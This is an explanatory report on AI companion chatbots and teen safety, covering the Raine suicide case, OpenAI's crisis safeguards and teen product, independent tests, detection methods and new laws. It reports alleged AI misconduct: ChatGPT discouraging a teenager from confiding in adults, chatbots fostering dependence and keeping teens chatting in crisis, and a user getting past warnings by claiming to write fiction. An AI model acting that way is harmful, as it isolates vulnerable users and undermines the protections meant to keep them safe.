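OpenAI argues that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. This could affect how a court assigns blame, but it doesn't make the safeguard adequate. People often hide suicidal thoughts, and claiming to write fiction is an obvious way to do it. A good safeguard would therefore check the person's earlier messages before treating a request as only fiction.

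#### The bond replaces other people

People may tell a companion things they tell nobody else because it is always available and doesn't seem shocked. This can bring relief, but then nobody who could visit, call a doctor or stay overnight knows about the danger. The Raines allege the worst version of this, in which ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in adults. Even without such discouragement, a user may not tell anyone else if telling the companion feels like enough.

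### How many users show signs of crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) appears to contain OpenAI's most recent published estimates. Platformer converted them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
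| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%* |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

*This figure also covers suicidal thoughts and indirect signs.

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also aren't diagnoses, because they come from software that looks for signs in text. The software misses people who don't write about their suicidal thoughts, and it may count people who aren't suicidal, such as a novelist researching a scene. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events could change the results considerably. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the rates were unchanged, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

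### What OpenAI changed for everyone

When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to professional help. It refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. In October 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians had helped develop or assess. The company tested it on difficult conversations, many chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

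| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The new model was clearly better by OpenAI's standards, but those standards are open to dispute, since clinicians judging the same answer agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests deliberately used hard cases, so the 9% rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

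OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, and later did more work on the problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to another. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. It may then reply more carefully to a request that looks harmless by itself.

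OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as a danger to themselves, although OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats.

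### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The protections apply automatically to users who give an age in that range or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. The estimate is based on the user's stated age, how old the account is, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, and what they talk about. OpenAI doesn't verify anyone's age.

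OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also refers to new rules in the under-18 section of its Model Spec. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The rules also forbid first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take a break and reminders that they are talking to an AI.

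Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when the child can't use ChatGPT. They can also receive alerts about possible self-harm and, since the launch, eating disorders. Both the parent and the teenager have to agree to the link (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*), so a teenager who is hiding a problem can refuse it. OpenAI says the product should be safe without parental controls.

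#### The warmth settings

On the day of the launch, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They objected that teenagers could still choose a "friendly" style and turn up the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. That warmth might affect a teenager emotionally, whatever the model says about its own feelings.

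Research on attachment supports their concern. Many adults bond with companions they know are artificial, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth. An assistant could reach that level without breaking the rule against claiming feelings. But the trial involved only adults, so it can't show how much these settings affect teenagers. Removing them could also make the product less appealing to a teenager who only wants a cheerful maths tutor.

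#### An independent test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with simulated teenage users in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk".

| Protection | What the testers found |
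|---|---|
| Moving under-18s into the teen version | Accounts registered to adults never switched over many days, even after testers said they were 13 |
| Alerts to linked parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new accounts that explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Referrals to crisis support | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that the testers considered warranted |
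| Limits on human-like behaviour | It still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it as a person |
| No sexual role-play | It refused explicit sexual role-play |

The testers did get alerts from accounts with several weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. They suspect alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a parent could get no alert when a child first reveals suicidal thoughts.

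Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the teen version of ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking the follow-up questions that keep people chatting. But the chatbot still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in crisis conversations. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

OpenAI has a reasonable point if its software relies on patterns that build up over weeks of real use, which a test account can't easily imitate. That would help explain the results for age prediction and alerts. It explains the missed referrals less well, because the model needs no account history to respond to an explicit statement of distress. Comparing results before and after the launch also can't separate the effects of the new protections from those of other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT at the time.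 The institute receives money from philanthropists and industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

The testers chose the prompts, so the findings don't measure the failure rate for real teenagers. They are still good evidence that the absence of an alert doesn't mean a child is safe.

### What other companies do

Character.AI took the most drastic step when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. For the teenagers it identifies, this removes the risk of a long, intense conversation with a character. Those who give a false age may still have access, and others may switch to another product. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, cites the risk of switching as a reason to offer teen versions. She told Axios that without a safe space, teenagers will "go to a less safe model experience". Her argument depends on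 the teen version being safer than the alternatives, which the October test puts in doubt.

Anthropic restricts its own Claude app to adults. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model should adjust its behaviour if there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a persona, but they can't stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Tests are needed to establish whether Claude follows these rules in a long conversation.

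In August 2026, Google made its assistant available to more children by turning on Gemini in Google Classroom. In Singh and colleagues' tests, two earlier Gemini models encouraged attachment more than the Claude models did. However, the tests simulated adult users, and a school may configure the assistant differently.

### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are planning suicide. A detector flags 95% of these 1,500 and only 1% of everyone else.

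| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 |

Only 12.5% of the 11,410 people flagged are planning suicide. The rest are false alarms, because the detector flags 95% of the few people who are planning suicide but also 1% of the far larger number who aren't. With a billion users, it would raise about ten million false alarms a week. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

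A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose the assistant asks each flagged person a careful question, and the answers correctly identify 90% of those in danger but leave 5% of the others flagged. About 1,780 people would remain flagged, and 72% of them would be in danger. But the system would miss about 220 people in danger, up from 75, because some would deny having a problem.

This trade-off may explain why ChatGPT seems to wait for repeated signs before it alerts a parent. Waiting avoids frightening a family over a song lyric or a history essay. But if a child is in immediate danger, the delay could do far more harm than a false alarm.

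### Checking every turn

Researchers have also tried to detect an unhealthy bond before it leads to a crisis. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an evaluator that looks for parasocial cues, or signs of a one-sided attachment to a character. After each message from the user or the chatbot, Claude Opus 4.1 assesses five times whether the whole conversation so far shows a parasocial relationship. The system can then block the conversation or rephrase the reply.

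The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a flattering chatbot but no such relationship, and ten showed neither. The table shows how many conversations were blocked under each of three rules.

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial (of 10) | Only flattering (of 10) | Neither (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
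| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Under the strictest rule for blocking, the evaluator caught every parasocial conversation within the first three exchanges and flagged no harmless ones. But 20 harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Under the other two rules, the evaluator easily confused flattery with attachment.

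The conversations were probably also easier to judge than real ones. A Claude model judged examples that Claude had written to illustrate each category, and one began with the user telling the chatbot, "You're the only source I trust now." Real attachment may develop over months without such a clear statement. People can also be attached without being in crisis, and vice versa. The evaluator processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, so running it on every conversation would be expensive.

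Longer simulated conversations can expose failures that a single question would miss, without putting anyone in danger. CompanionSafe found that risks grew over several turns, and Singh and colleagues' simulated users gradually deepened their bond with the companion. But a reply can't help or harm a simulated user, so to learn whether a safeguard works, researchers need to know what real people did after receiving it.

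### When a safeguard pushes someone away

A safeguard that looks successful in a test could leave a person in crisis more alone. Suppose someone tells a companion that they want to die, and a standard notice with a telephone number replaces the character they have talked to for a year. They may feel rejected at the moment they finally told someone. They may also learn to hide such thoughts next time, or move to a product that doesn't react to them.

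The objection that referrals alone can be insufficient is serious, though direct evidence for it is scarce. OpenAI's own defence in the Raine case suggests it may be right. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and if so, he kept talking to it afterwards. Repeating the same advice may have had little effect, or he may have found it easier to work around the warnings than to act on them.

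An assistant can refuse to give dangerous information without ending the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT plainly rejects the belief, offers a calming exercise, suggests contacting a friend or doctor, and invites the user to keep talking.

That last line could comfort someone who is afraid of being abandoned, but Common Sense Media criticised this kind of invitation. Whether it helps depends on what follows. "I'll stay here while you text your sister" uses the user's bond with the companion to encourage contact with another person, while "I'm always here for you" may make the sister seem unnecessary. A company could randomly assign several supportive replies that experts considered safe, then ask users who agreed to a follow-up whether they had contacted anyone. It shouldn't judge the replies by how long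 people kept chatting.

The more disruptive a response is, the more certain the company should be that the person is in danger. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so the company could show one to all 11,410 people flagged by the detector in the example. Contacting a parent could expose a teenager to anger or reveal a secret, and sending the police to 11,410 homes would mean nearly 10,000 visits to people who weren't planning suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It was exploring the less drastic option of letting people choose in advance a friend or relative for ChatGPT to contact in an emergency.

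## What does the law require?

Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether a companion had to tell users it was software or refer a suicidal user to a helpline. American states have begun to require these safeguards, mostly for children, and the European Commission has proposed rules. The laws vary widely in which products they cover, and lawmakers wrote them with one user and one chatbot in mind.

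### What twelve states demand

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) groups their requirements under four headings.

| Demand | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | All twelve | Some require repeated notices. Washington's law also forbids chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age |
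| Respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps if the signs are severe or keep recurring |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Most of these laws apply once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor |
| Make no false claim to be a licensed professional | Several | Colorado's law covers lawyers and dietitians as well as mental health workers |

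The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Since September, California and New York have each added a second, stricter law for minors.

Connecticut's law is unusual because it concerns what a chatbot could do. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A determined user can get a language model to produce many things its developer tried to prevent, so a strict reading of the law could come close to banning companion chatbots for minors.

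Several states have focused on children partly because a White House executive order discourages states from regulating AI but makes an exception for child safety, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. The study found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, so laws that protect only minors leave out many of the people at risk.

### California

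The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a product can do rather than how a company sells it, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general assistants. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's own operations, along with some video game characters and smart speakers.

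For users of any age, a company must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and publish its details. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

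From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a product has many distressed users or that it detects them well, so these reports alone won't show which products are safest.

California's second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", became law on 10 September 2026. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets out the main duties of companies that admit children, which begin on 1 July 2027:

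- **Default limits:** Memory and push notifications are off, and children can chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.
- **Behaviour:** Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks or giving praise "disproportionate to the context".
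- **Crisis:** If a child seems about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.
- **Data:** Companies may not sell personal information that they gathered from a child through the chatbot.
- **Oversight:** Companies must assess risks before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot. Independent audits follow, with the first due by 2029 for existing products.

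Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors, but their replacements don't start until July. For those six months, California would apparently have no chatbot-specific requirement to remind minors to take a break or to keep sexual images from them, though other child-protection laws would still apply.

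### New York

New York's first law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its definition is narrower than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), the law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A product that never asks emotional questions unprompted would fall outside the definition.

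*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) protects adults as well as children. Companies must have a crisis protocol and tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours as it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year for one continuing violation.

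The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every chatbot. It lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may provide only to users it has established are adults. These include claiming human emotions, implying a personal relationship, offering personal opinions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. Violations can cost $25,000 each, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

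One of the twelve features concerns memory. California's law and the European proposal also restrict what a chatbot may remember about a minor, but they treat safety differently.

| | Rule for minors | Exception for safety |
|---|---|---|
| California, from July 2027 | Memory is off unless a linked parent turns it on | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | No use of health or personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | None in the text |
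| European proposal | No reuse of earlier conversations by default | Yes |

Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant on Monday that she wants to die, then starts a new chat on Tuesday with a harmless-looking question about medicine. OpenAI created its safety summaries for cases like this. New York's law, read literally, would forbid the assistant from using what she said on Monday. The attorney general can issue regulations and should make clarifying this point a priority.

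### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS. In late October, Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. Several bills are under consideration:

- The **GUARD Act** would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification for every companion account.
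- The **Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act**, which has passed the House, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks after three hours.
- The **SAFE BOTs Act** has similar reminders and would fund no ban, but it would direct the health department to study chatbots' effects on minors for four years. It would also block state laws on the same matters.
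- The **SAFE KIDS Act**, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds to concerns about children relying on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

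A Senate committee has advanced four child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. They conflict with the House package, which several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

A federal law could also weaken existing protections. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a broader draft AI bill would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill could free companies from some state rules on companions before those rules have had time to work.

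The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and the company now called SpaceXAI to explain how they test companions for safety, limit harm to children and warn families about risks. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), three organisations had sent the commission a complaint earlier that year accusing Replika's maker, Luka, of deceptive marketing and manipulative sales tactics.

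### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans distorting behaviour in this way by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A companion that keeps Maya up for ten minutes with a plea probably wouldn't meet that standard, but one that persuades her to stop taking medication might. A separate duty, now in effect, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

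*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) points out that these rules weren't written for people who form relationships with chatbots. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill with the same initials. The proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions. Providers of chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would also have to monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games couldn't switch on a chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use one.

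The KIDS Act is only a proposal, but European regulators have already used privacy law against a companion company. Italy's data protection authority issued its first order against Replika's maker in 2023 and fined the company €5 million in 2025. Mills lists the grounds for the fine as inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency, none of which required proof that Replika had made anyone dependent.

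In December 2025, China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, intervene if someone showed signs of addiction, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they were going to kill themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation. Such rules might help companies detect problems early, but they would also require companies to monitor their users' feelings.

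### Four products under five sets of rules

The table shows how the California and New York laws and the European proposal apply to four kinds of product. Courts may interpret some of the definitions differently.

| | Dedicated companion app | General assistant with memory | Assistant in a family group chat | Agent in a workplace channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably exempt |
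| New York's first law | Covered if it asks emotional questions unprompted | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Exempt |
| California's Adam's Law | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Exempt if only for staff |
| New York's second law | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| European KIDS Act proposal | Covered if accessible to minors | Covered if accessible to minors | Probably covered if accessible to minors | Probably not covered |

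Whether a law covers general assistants depends on its definitions. New York's first law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could therefore claim the exclusion by calling its product a work tool, even if many people use it as a companion. The second law prevents this by exempting such a tool only if it can't respond on other topics. Most people in Sahandi and Banks's sample had a general assistant as their companion, so a law limited to dedicated apps would not have covered those assistants. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companions and chatbots used for companionship isn't meaningful for policy.

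The family assistant is harder to classify. Eichen and Leong read California's definition as requiring that a system be able to recall a user's past interactions. ChatGPT's group chats didn't use personal memory, but a conversation could continue for months. It is unclear whether that counts as sustaining a relationship.

The workplace exemptions depend on who provides the agent and why, not on how it behaves. That makes sense for a tool that summarises meetings, but an employer could also give staff an agent that has a name and a face and regularly asks how they feel, and New York's laws still wouldn't apply. Nor would those laws protect a 17-year-old with a weekend job in the employer's channel. Of the original twelve laws, only Hawaii's has no exception for business use.

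#### When several people share the conversation

None of the four California and New York laws has a rule for conversations with several users. If two parents and their 14-year-old son share a thread with an assistant, New York's second law lets the assistant flatter the parents, provided the company has checked their ages, but not the son, who reads the same replies. The safest course is to apply the child's rules to everyone, as OpenAI's group chats did for sensitive content.

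Other duties are harder to adapt to a group chat. If the son writes that he wants to hurt himself, the company must refer him to a crisis service, but the laws don't specify whether his family should see the referral. New York's memory limit covers personal information "acquired from the user", so it may not cover what his mother types about his health. California's daily time limit doesn't make clear whether the time his parents spend writing counts toward his two hours.

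Adam's Law links parents' and children's accounts, but only for supervision. It doesn't cover whose instructions an assistant should follow or what the assistant may reveal to other members of a group. Privacy law comes closer to addressing these questions, since the European Union's data protection rules protect anyone whose personal data a company processes, even if that person never uses the product.

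### How could anyone prove dependence?

The European proposal requires companies to predict which designs are likely to make children emotionally dependent. Even Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial couldn't clearly separate dependence from an ordinary bond, and repeating it with children would be ethically difficult. Roeingh also notes that the same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

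Monitoring after release could reveal problems that a short test misses. But the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from the duty to monitor, and these may include some makers of dedicated companions. Roeingh also criticises the main article for not expressly addressing training, which can make a chatbot agreeable and relationship-seeking without anyone adding a feature.

New York avoids the problem by banning specific behaviours, whether or not they cause dependence. These behaviours are easier to check in a transcript, but the list can cover harmless conversation. If a teenager writes that she got a part in the school play, an assistant might answer, "Well done! Are you nervous?" A strict official could call that flattery followed by an unprompted emotional question. California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" would more clearly allow the reply. Justine Gluck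 of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that New York's wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### Do reminders and time limits help?

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human can correct a false belief, but it may do little for the many attached users who already know. Few studies seem to have directly tested the reminders in these laws.

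Many people would also never see a reminder that appears only after three hours of continuous use. People in Sahandi and Banks's sample averaged about 47 minutes a day with their AI, so on an average day they would see New York's daily notice but wouldn't reach the three-hour notice or even California's one-hour session limit for children. Both mainly affect the heaviest users, who may need them most but may also switch to another app.

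### Age checks and privacy

Adam's Law relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which collects the user's age at setup and passes an age bracket to each app. For a chatbot on a website, companies would have to use other methods. California's proposed regulations allow facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but companies could not simply ask users their age.

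New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must also delete the age data after the check. Deletion reduces the risk of a later leak, but adults who want an unrestricted chatbot still have to prove their age. Treating everyone as a child instead would protect privacy but give adults a companion without memory by default.

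### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. According to JCOTS, it is unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech and whether users have a right to receive it. JCOTS considered it too early to tell whether companies would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

New York's second law seems more open to legal challenge than most, because it defines many of the "design features" it bans by what a reply contains, such as a personal opinion. Rules on memory, notifications or session length don't depend on the viewpoint or subject of a conversation, so they may be easier to defend. If a court struck down one of the law's twelve prohibitions, its severability clause would allow the rest to stand.

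### Which companies get an exemption?

McQue reports that technology companies want states to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers changed it at the industry's request, including by exempting some video games and smart speakers. Several other states then used SB 243 as a model.

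Some of the industry's objections to Adam's Law were practical. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its obligations overly prescriptive, and TechNet, a trade association, was concerned about overlap with SB 243. A startup group complained that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. The Children's Advocacy Institute, by contrast, said a companion bill did too little to protect children, according to the Assembly's analysis of that bill.

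The final version of Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. The exemption saves startups money, but it probably also covers most makers of dedicated companion apps. The largest general assistants would then have independent audits years before many products whose main purpose is to form a relationship.

### Should children have access at all?

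*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against banning chatbots for minors. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation, but says a ban would cut children off from useful tools instead of targeting the dangers. Ambrose also opposes age checks for all users, time limits set by law, reliance on warning labels, and treating heavy use as addiction, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could create inconsistent rules that are costly to follow and do little for children.

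Ambrose would instead let parents mark a child's device once, so that apps could recognise it without collecting more personal data. Parents would also get better controls, and lawmakers would set rules for conversations about suicide and for AI that offers licensed professional services. This plan requires less data than checking everyone's age, but it fails when a parent doesn't mark the device or a child uses someone else's.

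Supporters of stronger laws reply that parents can't manage different controls on every product, and that companies' voluntary safeguards have often fallen short. JCOTS draws this lesson from social media, where governments waited for conclusive evidence while companies withheld the data that researchers needed. The missing parental alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens add to the concern about voluntary safeguards. JCOTS doesn't recommend a general ban either, but favours rules on design, protection for users of all ages from extreme harm, and compulsory disclosure of safety information.

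The case against bans is therefore strongest for measures such as the GUARD Act, which would exclude a 17-year-old from every AI companion, however well it behaved. It is weaker for laws that restrict particular behaviours, such as Adam's Law, under which a child can still use an assistant for homework but the company has to stop it from declaring love or urging the child to come back.
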